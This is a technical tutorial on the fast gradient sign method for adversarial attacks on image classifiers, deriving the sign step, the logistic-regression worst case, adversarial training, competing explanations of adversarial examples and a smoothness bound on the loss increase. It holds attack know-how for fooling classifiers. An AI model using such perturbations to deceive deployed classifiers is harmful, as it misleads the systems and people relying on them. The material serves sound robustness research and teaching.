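# The Fast Gradient Sign Method: deriving the attack, bounding its effect on the loss, and training with it

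## What the method does and the problem it was made for

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, so that the model gets it wrong. It moves every component of the input up or down by the same small amount, and it takes all the directions from one gradient computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, both as an attack on neural networks and as a quick way to generate altered images to train them on. Stronger attacks have existed for years, but FGSM is still used, mostly because it takes little computation. A line of research on fast robust training methods builds on it, and Pan and Yao (2026) compare more than twenty of these methods in *FastAT Benchmark*.

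### One loss, two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each of K classes. For an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 because the image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. The softmax function turns the scores z(1), …, z(K), called logits, into probabilities p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j), and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability.

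Training needs a single number for how wrong the model is on an example. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

J = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σₖ exp z(k)

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

This loss depends on the model's weights θ as well as on x and y. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss on a fixed example. An attack instead changes x to raise the loss, using the gradient with respect to x while the weights and label stay fixed. We can then write the loss as J(x) and its gradient, the input gradient, as g. Each of the d entries of g is the rate at which the loss changes as that component of the input increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a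 network, computes either gradient with one forward and one backward computation, which together make one pass.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the input gradient of the cross-entropy. Their expression rearranges to

g = Σ p(k) · [∇z(k) − ∇z(y)], with the sum over the wrong classes k ≠ y.

Each bracket is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the correct one, and its weight is the probability that the wrong class already has. A small step along g therefore favours the wrong classes that were already most probable. When the model is very confident in the correct class, p(y) is almost 1 and every weight is almost 0, so rounding can turn g into exact zeros, which give the attack no direction to step in.

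### Adversarial examples and the budget

For an input x that the model classifies correctly, Croce and Hein define an adversarial example as a valid input x′ that lies within a distance ε of x and that the model puts in a different class. For images, an input is valid if every component is between 0 and 1. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term more loosely as a modified sample that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction.

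Papers differ in what they call "adversarial", and the difference affects how to interpret a success rate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call every image that an attack produces "adversarial", but warn that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. Under the stricter definition, which requires a misclassification, an FGSM image that the model still classifies correctly is a failed attempt.

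These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

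"Within a distance ε" needs a way of measuring distance, and three are in common use. For the vector (3, −4, 0):

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute component, here 4;
- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute components, here 7;
- the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, here √(9 + 16) = 5.

FGSM limits the size of the change with the ℓ∞ norm. Its budget ε caps the change to each component but not how many components change, so an attacker may as well change all of them. In high dimension, the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of such a change are much larger than its ℓ∞ norm. If every one of the 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 image moves by 8/255, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

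An ℓ∞ budget suits images because of how computers store them. Each colour value usually has 8 bits, which gives 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to a change smaller, in every component, than the precision of the data, because a sensor or file format would have discarded that information.

That argument only covers budgets smaller than those now in use. The customary budget on CIFAR-10, which Pan (2026) also uses in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, is 8/255, or eight levels, which an 8-bit file can store. For budgets of this size, the case rests on human perception. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning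 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, likewise use the ℓ∞ limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and leave better measures to future research. So 8/255 is a convention that makes results comparable, and nobody has derived it.

Computing g requires the model's architecture and weights, so FGSM is a white-box attack, which NIST defines as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Developers testing their own model already have this knowledge. Outsiders may not need it, because Szegedy and colleagues found that a fairly large share of the examples they made for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data. An attacker can therefore build examples on a substitute model, though they may not fool the target.

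### The step itself

With these pieces the method fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The attack computes the gradient g once and takes the sign of each component, which is +1, −1 or 0. If three components of g are 0.002, −0.7 and 0, a budget of 8/255 changes the corresponding inputs by +8/255, −8/255 and 0. The method discards the magnitudes, so an input that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. When the budget limits each input separately, no other change within that limit raises a linear loss by more.

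Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. Adding a perturbation too faint to see changed the network's classification of an image. They used an ε of 0.007, which is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers. Because of that conversion, ε differs from 1/255, which is about 0.004.

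### The slower method before it

Attacks of this general kind are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently began using gradients to find inputs that fool neural networks. One of the groups, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" for these inputs.

Their formulation starts from the opposite end to FGSM. They choose a wrong class l in advance and look for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f return it:

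minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every component of x + r between 0 and 1.

This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they replaced the condition on the class with a penalty and minimised c·‖r‖ plus the loss of x + r against the label l. The constant c > 0 sets the weight given to keeping the change small relative to matching l. For a given c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients and keeps every component within its bounds. They also had to search over c. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the aim as finding the value of c whose solution is an adversarial example at minimum distance. Each value tried requires another optimisation, and each iteration needs at least one new gradient.

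Szegedy and colleagues' attack found an adversarial example for every sample on every network they studied, and each was hard to tell from the original by eye. The attack also gives an estimate of how far a given image is from being misclassified. FGSM does not, because it fixes the distance beforehand and tries to increase the loss as much as possible within it.

The computing time needed to make adversarial examples began to matter when Szegedy and colleagues tried to train on them. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced a random part of it, and mixed the pool into the training data of a small network for handwritten digits. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw this improvement only when they also made adversarial examples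 for the outputs of the network's inner layers. Their goal was better accuracy on unaltered digits, and they did not measure resistance to attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues say this inner optimisation took so much computation that such training was impractical and nobody could experiment with it much. In a modern run, Pan and Yao train for 100 epochs, or full passes through the data, on the 49,000 CIFAR-10 images left after they set 1,000 aside for validation. Generating a new perturbation for every image in every epoch would take 4.9 million attacks. FGSM needs one extra gradient computation per attack, while L-BFGS needs as many as each search takes. Because adversarial training had already been tried on digits, FGSM training seems better described as the first practical adversarial training method than as the first one, which is what Pan and Yao call it.

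### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs perturbed against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack. It is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation δ can cause with the current weights. The minimisation outside is ordinary training, with this worst-case loss in place of the loss on the original image. In practice, an attack computes δ for each batch of images, and the optimiser then updates the weights as if x + δ were the training image.

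If the worst-case loss were small on an example, no perturbation within the budget could fool the model there. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a network of realistic size. An attack finds one permitted perturbation δ, and the loss at δ is at most the worst-case loss. Training against a weak attack therefore lowers an underestimate of the worst-case loss without necessarily lowering the worst-case loss itself. FGSM tries to find the maximum in one step, and training on it can lead to what Pan and others call catastrophic overfitting, where the model still withstands FGSM but has lost nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks.

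The standard stronger attack, projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K), repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size. It starts at x or at a random point within ε of x. At each step, it computes the gradient at the current point, moves a small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to stay within ε of x and in the valid range. PGD-K requires K forward and backward passes. With a single step of size ε starting from x, it is the same as FGSM.

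Kurakin and colleagues had already used such a scheme, moving each pixel value by one level at a time. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that it solves the inner problem reasonably well. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out rare, much worse perturbations that gradient steps never reach.

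PGD sometimes fails, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein blame its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and they designed AutoAttack to replace it in testing. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from published defences. For all but one, they measured lower robustness than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

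Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. A robust accuracy figure has to specify both the attack and the budget. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a network trained on PGD examples from CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 85.4%. Its robust accuracy was 48.4% under PGD-10, 46.3% under PGD-50 and 44.3% under AutoAttack.

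## Deriving the sign step

The sign step solves a simplified version of the attacker's problem exactly. The simplification replaces the loss near x with a linear function. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by the dot product of δ with the input gradient:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

J(x) is fixed, so the attacker has to maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

### One component at a time

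The ℓ∞ budget limits each component of δ separately, to the range from −ε to ε, and each component appears in only one term of the sum. The problem therefore splits into d small ones: choose δᵢ to make gᵢδᵢ as large as possible. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. If it is zero, the choice makes no difference, and the sign function leaves that component alone. Each component then adds ε|gᵢ| to the sum, which gives

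δ = ε·sign(g), with a first-order gain of ε·Σᵢ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

For g = (0.6, −0.2, 0.05, 0) and ε = 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) and the gain is 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. The first component contributes 0.060 of that and the third only 0.005.

The same reasoning applies when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If a pixel is already at 1 and its gradient is positive, the best permitted change is zero. Clipping x + ε·sign(g) to this range therefore solves the linear problem under both the ε limit and the pixel limits.

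### Other budgets and dual norms

Hölder's inequality gives the same answer in one line and extends it to other ways of measuring distance. For p and q of at least 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1, it states that

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖q · ‖δ‖p.

With p = ∞ and q = 1, no permitted perturbation δ can make g·δ larger than ε‖g‖₁. The sign step reaches this bound, so it is optimal. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, meaning that the q-norm of g is the largest value g·δ can take when the p-norm of δ is at most 1.

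For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the best step is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖q)^(q−1), with a gain of ε‖g‖q.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives this family with Lagrange multipliers. The exponent q − 1 controls how much the step depends on the magnitudes of the gradient's components. As p rises towards ∞, the exponent falls to 0 and every component with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, which gives FGSM. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step is proportional to g. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and only the component with the largest gradient magnitude moves. If several components tie for largest, any division of the budget among them is optimal, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.

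The steps for the example gradient, with ε = 0.1 in each norm, are:

| Budget | Best step | Step in the example | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100, 0) | ε‖g‖₁ = 0.085 |
| ℓ2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | (0.095, −0.032, 0.008, 0) | ε‖g‖₂ ≈ 0.063 |
| ℓ1 | ε·sign(gᵢ) on the largest component | (0.100, 0, 0, 0) | ε‖g‖∞ = 0.060 |

With the same ε, the ℓ∞ budget allows more perturbations than the other two, so its larger gain is expected. Comparing steps of equal Euclidean length is fairer. The sign step in the example has length 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.173. A step of that length along g gains about 0.110, or 29% more, but it moves the first component by 0.164, which exceeds the budget of 0.1. If we shrink this step until its first component fits, the gain drops to 0.067, below the sign step's 0.085.

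Much of the Euclidean length of an FGSM perturbation therefore comes from components that hardly affect the loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, tested how much those components matter for a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s. They multiplied the unit-length gradient by 100 and clipped each component to ±ε, which left most components at ±ε and the smallest ones closer to zero. The classifier's error was 58.9%, compared with 59.1% under FGSM, and the mean Euclidean distortion fell from 4.57% to 4.00%.

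When the loss is not linear, the sign step is only nearly optimal. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after the step falls short of the maximum within the budget by an amount of order ε².

### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a weight vector w and a bias b. It gives class +1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its cross-entropy loss is

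J(x) = softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. Softplus is an increasing function, so the attacker raises the loss most by making the margin as small as possible. The margin is linear in x, so this time the linear problem is the real one. A perturbation changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the lowest value of that within the budget is −ε‖w‖₁, at δ = −εy·sign(w). The worst-case loss is therefore

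softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

FGSM finds this perturbation. The input gradient is g = −y·σ(−y(w·x + b))·w, and σ is always positive, so sign(g) = −y·sign(w). *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) proves the result for any norm, and the perturbation there also includes the label y.

The attack changes a correct prediction when ε is greater than y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₁. This ratio is the ℓ∞ distance from x to the decision boundary.

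With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer exact even for a linear classifier. The worst perturbation is still at a corner of the permitted box, but the corner FGSM uses depends on the class probabilities at x, and a different corner may give a higher loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues print a different formula for the worst-case loss, softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which multiplies the penalty ε‖w‖₁ by y. The two formulas agree for y = +1, but for y = −1 the printed one becomes softplus(w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁), so the attack would lower the loss. For example, if an image with label −1 has w·x + b = −1 and ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3, the loss is 0.313 before the attack and 0.403 after the worst perturbation, but the printed formula gives 0.241.

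The mistake probably comes from the paper's remark that the sign of the gradient is −sign(w), which holds only for y = +1. Adding −ε·sign(w) to an image with y = −1 pushes it further onto the correct side of the boundary. The paper's experiment must have used the right step, though, because at ε = 0.25 the logistic regression misclassified 99% of the perturbed 3s and 7s, compared with 1.6% of the originals. An attack that helped the model on one of the two classes could not have come close to 99%. In the correct closed form for training, y multiplies only the margin.

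### Comparison with ℓ1 weight decay

Training on the worst-case loss penalises ‖w‖₁, and so does ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss for some fixed λ. The difference is that the adversarial penalty sits inside the softplus. If we hold the margin fixed and differentiate the worst-case loss with respect to ‖w‖₁, we get the strength of the penalty from one example:

ε · σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

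This is close to ε for an example that the model gets badly wrong, and it is ε/2 when the attack just reaches the boundary. It is much smaller for an example that keeps a large margin under attack, about 0.0017 when ε = 0.25 and the remaining margin is 5. Weight decay pushes on the weights with the same strength whatever the margins are, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues call it more "worst case" than adversarial training. They add that the adversarial penalty does not always shrink. A model that underfits never reaches large margins, and adversarial training makes it underfit more.

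They expected the gap to widen for larger models. In a classifier with many outputs, weight decay treats each output as if an attacker could perturb it independently, although a single δ usually cannot align with every class's weights at once. They tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits using maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. Weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

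Galloway and colleagues view weight decay more favourably. They describe adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as rescaling the loss. On the same 3s and 7s, ℓ2 weight decay, with the weights initialised to the average 3 minus the average 7, reduced the FGSM error from 99% to 59%. It also raised the error on unaltered digits from 1.6% to 4%. A very strong ℓ1 penalty reduced the FGSM error to 25%, but they cite that figure to warn against judging a model by its score at a single budget.

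The loss also affects how closely the two kinds of training match. In linear regression with squared error, where y is a number to predict, the worst-case loss is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)². *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) shows that adversarial training can coincide with lasso or ridge regression, which add an ℓ1 and a squared ℓ2 penalty, respectively, to linear regression. This requires more data than parameters, inputs distributed symmetrically around zero and a suitable budget. With more parameters than data and a budget below a certain threshold, adversarial training instead gives the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly.

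### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same term, ε‖w‖₁, to explain why adversarial examples exist. If w has n weights with a mean absolute size of m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and the sign step changes the activation w·x by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε as n increases, but its effect on the activation grows in proportion to n. Changes too small to notice in any single input can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

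For 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the activation shifts by about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, about 55 times smaller. This fits the earlier finding that networks withstand random noise far better than adversarial changes.

The argument so far is arithmetic about linear models. The hypothesis is that neural networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers favour nearly linear components, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), because they make training easier. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The researchers took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for the hypothesis. They also traced a maxout network's logits for one digit as ε varied. The logits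 followed visibly straight segments, and the misclassification was stable over a wide range of ε.

The hypothesis would also explain why some adversarial examples fool several models. In a linear model, any direction with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, so models with similar weights share many harmful directions. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a network of radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain all of these shared mistakes.

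*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) proposes a narrower version of the linearity hypothesis, in which convolutional networks are linear only for small changes to images in which they recognise an object. The error of this local approximation was orders of magnitude smaller than the error of treating the network as linear everywhere.

### The boundary-tilting critique

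Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that εmn means little by itself. The activation w·x also grows with n if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio of the change to the activation stays constant. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a wide gap between the classes, at each size. Both SVMs had an error of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was almost the same, 0.164 and 0.155 respectively, although the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

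The experiment adds dimensions only by interpolation. Interpolated pixels repeat their neighbours, so the activation and the attack's effect on it grow in proportion. If the new pixels instead added independent terms that averaged to zero, the activation would grow only as √n while ε‖w‖₁ still grew as n. High dimension can therefore make a linear model vulnerable, but does not always do so.

Their second argument uses a linear classification problem that has no adversarial examples. In images of 100 × 100 pixels, the left half is random noise and the right half is all black for one class and all white for the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and to weight the right half evenly. Moving an image from the black class to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the classes. By the distance formula from logistic regression,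 this takes a perturbation of 0.5 per pixel, which is the margin of 2,500 divided by the ℓ1 norm of 5,000. The sum εmn is large here, but the margin is just as large.

Tanay and Griffin also argue that the linear models in the original evidence have a different problem from deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on digits are easy to see and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise.

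In their alternative account, adversarial examples exist where the decision boundary lies close to the data. Images in a dataset vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance and come very close to the images while still classifying nearly all of them as before. In one calculation with normally distributed data, the variance in the tilting direction was a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the classification of only 0.2% of the points.

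Tanay and Griffin found this tilt in linear SVMs that overfitted. When they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and trained without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, but barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it. With proper regularisation, the adversarial examples were very weak. This is good evidence that a linear model can have either kind of adversarial example, depending on how it was trained. For deep networks, they only hypothesise a non-linear equivalent of tilting, and say they do not know how to regularise such networks effectively.

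Neither account has prevailed. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted hypothesis, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still calls the question open. The 2024 paper also lists a third candidate, "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the class but can change under small perturbations.

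### Counting linear regions

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which the logits are exactly a linear function of the input plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed ExactLine, a method that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. They applied it to lines joining test images to their misclassified FGSM versions, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

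The lines from images to their FGSM versions crossed many regions, whereas the strictest form of the linear explanation would put both endpoints in the same region. FGSM directions also crossed more regions than random directions did. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10.

As Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise, the explanation requires only that the gradient stay roughly constant along the line, which can happen even if the path crosses hundreds of regions, provided their slopes are almost the same. They therefore compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line and found a mean error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to be robust often had fewer regions along these lines, up to five times fewer, although PGD-trained networks on MNIST were an exception. If too much linearity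 caused the vulnerability, robust networks should have been less linear.

The 250% figure is harder to interpret than the region counts, because the gradient of the loss can change greatly even when the logits are exactly linear. In logistic regression, a step that cuts the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.4 makes g six times as long, a 500% change, but no component changes sign. The figure is therefore evidence against linearity only if it describes the logits rather than the loss.

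### Why the attack can work anyway

FGSM needs much less than a linear network. The exact change in the loss along the step δ is

J(x + δ) − J(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇J(x + tδ)·δ dt,

so only the slope in the direction of δ counts, averaged over the path. The gradient can turn a long way in other directions without affecting the result. In the example with g = (0.6, −0.2, 0.05, 0), the step leaves the fourth input alone. Suppose that the fourth component of the gradient jumps from 0 to 1.6 immediately after the start. The gradient has then changed by about 250% of its original length, but the step still gains 0.085.

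Whether that gain changes the prediction depends on the distance to the boundary, which the derivation takes as given. If training has tilted the boundary towards the data, a sign step can reach it whether or not the network is linear. The attack is less effective when the slope of the loss along δ falls or reverses before the step ends, because a full-size step can then increase the loss less than a shorter one would.

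## How much one step must raise the loss

The slope of the loss along the step may fall before the step ends, and the size of that fall depends on how quickly the gradient can change. If the gradient can change without limit over a short distance, no rise is certain. The usual assumption that rules this out is smoothness. A loss is L-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most L times the Euclidean distance between any two inputs u and v:

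‖∇J(u) − ∇J(v)‖₂ ≤ L‖u − v‖₂.

When J has second derivatives, L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss in any direction, whether it curves upwards or downwards. Under this assumption FGSM has a guaranteed effect:

J(x + ε·sign(g)) ≥ J(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − (L/2)ε²d.

The middle term is the first-order gain. The last one, the error term, is the most that curvature can take away from it.

### The proof

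Write δ = ε·sign(g) and start from the exact change in the loss along the step. Splitting the gradient at each point into its starting value g and the change since then gives

J(x + δ) − J(x) = g·δ + ∫₀¹ [∇J(x + tδ) − g]·δ dt.

The first term is ε‖g‖₁. To bound the integral, we use the change in the gradient along the step. At a fraction t of the way, the input has moved a distance t‖δ‖₂, so the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖δ‖₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change lowers the slope along the step by at most Lt‖δ‖₂², with the worst case when it points directly against δ. Integrating this bound over t from 0 to 1 gives a factor of one half, so the integral is at least −(L/2)‖δ‖₂².

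Each component of δ is +ε or −ε where g is nonzero and 0 elsewhere, so ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ε²d, with equality exactly when no component of g is zero. Substituting ε²d for ‖δ‖₂² completes the proof.

This bound cannot be improved under these assumptions, because the loss J(x) = g·x − (L/2)‖x‖₂² attains it. Its gradient at x = 0 is g, and the sign step from there raises the loss by exactly ε‖g‖₁ − (L/2)ε²d. The proof uses smoothness only on the line segment from x to x + δ, so the bound holds even if the loss is not smooth elsewhere.

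The input x need not be an image. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) add the sign step to a language model's hidden activations to train a small classifier that recognises undesired content. In that case, d is the number of activations in the layer.

### Budgets, and the distance from the best perturbation

The gain grows in proportion to ε and the error term in proportion to ε², so the guarantee first rises with the budget and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero gives the budget with the largest guaranteed rise:

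ε = ‖g‖₁/(Ld), where the rise is at least ‖g‖₁²/(2Ld).

The guaranteed increase in the loss reaches zero at twice that budget, 2‖g‖₁/(Ld). For larger budgets, the bound no longer rules out a decrease, though it does not imply one.

The same integral also limits how far any other perturbation can raise the loss. If the change in the gradient always points along the perturbation instead of against it, curvature adds at most (L/2)ε²d. No perturbation within the budget has a first-order gain above ε‖g‖₁, so the worst-case loss is at most

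J(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + (L/2)ε²d.

The lower bound for FGSM is Lε²d below this ceiling, so FGSM raises the loss to within Lε²d of the loss under the best perturbation in the box. This makes explicit the order-ε² shortfall from the derivation. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) applies the upper bound to each step of a multi-step attack, where a step of Euclidean length at most α raises the loss by at most α‖g‖₂ + (L/2)α².

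A small value of Lε²d means that a multi-step attack cannot find a much higher loss than FGSM does. A large value only allows a difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured networks on both sides. They took a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained it normally on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around test images. With a budget of 4/255, the accuracies were:

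| Network | Under FGSM | Under PGD with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 56.9% |

An evaluator who ran only FGSM on the strongly curved loss would have missed nearly all of the remaining vulnerability. On the flatter loss, accuracy under the two attacks differs by about four points. The experiment compares accuracies, while the theorem is about losses, so they agree only qualitatively.

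### A worked case at CIFAR-10 size

As an invented example, suppose an image has d = 3,072 components, its gradient has ‖g‖₁ = 40, and L = 0.5. At ε = 8/255, the gain is 40 × 0.0314 = 1.255 and the error term is 0.25 × 0.000984 × 3,072 = 0.756, so the loss must rise by at least about 0.50. Doubling ε doubles the gain to 2.51 but quadruples the error term to 3.02, so the bound no longer guarantees that the loss rises.

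| Budget | First-order gain | Guaranteed rise under FGSM | Upper limit on the rise for any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 8/255 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 12/255 | 1.88 | 0.18 | 3.58 |
| 16/255 | 2.51 | −0.51 | 5.53 |

The guaranteed rise is largest for a step of about 6.6/255, where it is 0.52, and reaches zero at about 13.3/255. The negative bound at 16/255 applies only to a step of that full size. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can instead take a sign step of 6.6/255, which raises the loss by at least 0.52, so the worst-case loss within that budget is at least J(x) + 0.52.

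The bound of −0.51 on the change in loss is also very weak for that step. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the model starts with a loss of 0.1, no perturbation can lower it by more than 0.1, even without the bound.

A defender can use the right-hand column. A loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is right. If this image's loss starts at 0.1, no perturbation of up to 3/255 can raise it above 0.68, so no attack of that size can change the prediction. At 4/255 the upper bound is 0.92, and the prediction is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Both guarantees depend on a trustworthy value of L.

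### Where the dimension comes from

The budget limits the ℓ∞ size of the step, but L-smoothness limits how fast the gradient changes with Euclidean distance. The factor d converts the step's squared ℓ∞ size into its squared Euclidean length. An 8/255 step has a Euclidean length of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 colour image.

The effect of more components on the guarantee depends on how the gradient changes as d grows. Suppose first that its Euclidean length stays fixed. By Cauchy–Schwarz, ‖g‖₁ is at most √d·‖g‖₂, with equality when all components have the same magnitude. The gain therefore grows at most as √d, while the error term grows as d if L stays fixed. The break-even budget is at most 2‖g‖₂/(L√d), so quadrupling d halves this limit.

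Suppose instead that the mean magnitude of the gradient's components stays fixed at m. Then ‖g‖₁ = md, and the gain and the error term both grow in proportion to d. The break-even budget is therefore 2m/L for any d, and at any smaller fixed budget the guaranteed rise increases with d. The gradient must get longer as the image grows, because ‖g‖₂ is at least m√d.

### Smoothness measured in the attack's own norm

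We can remove d from the formula by measuring smoothness differently. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, study an optimiser that trains a network by moving every weight by the same amount, which is the FGSM step applied to weights with its direction reversed. They define smoothness for any norm by measuring the step in that norm and the change in the gradient in the dual norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, the definition is

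‖∇J(u) − ∇J(v)‖₁ ≤ L∞‖u − v‖∞.

Repeating the proof with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

J(x + ε·sign(g)) ≥ J(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − (L∞/2)ε².

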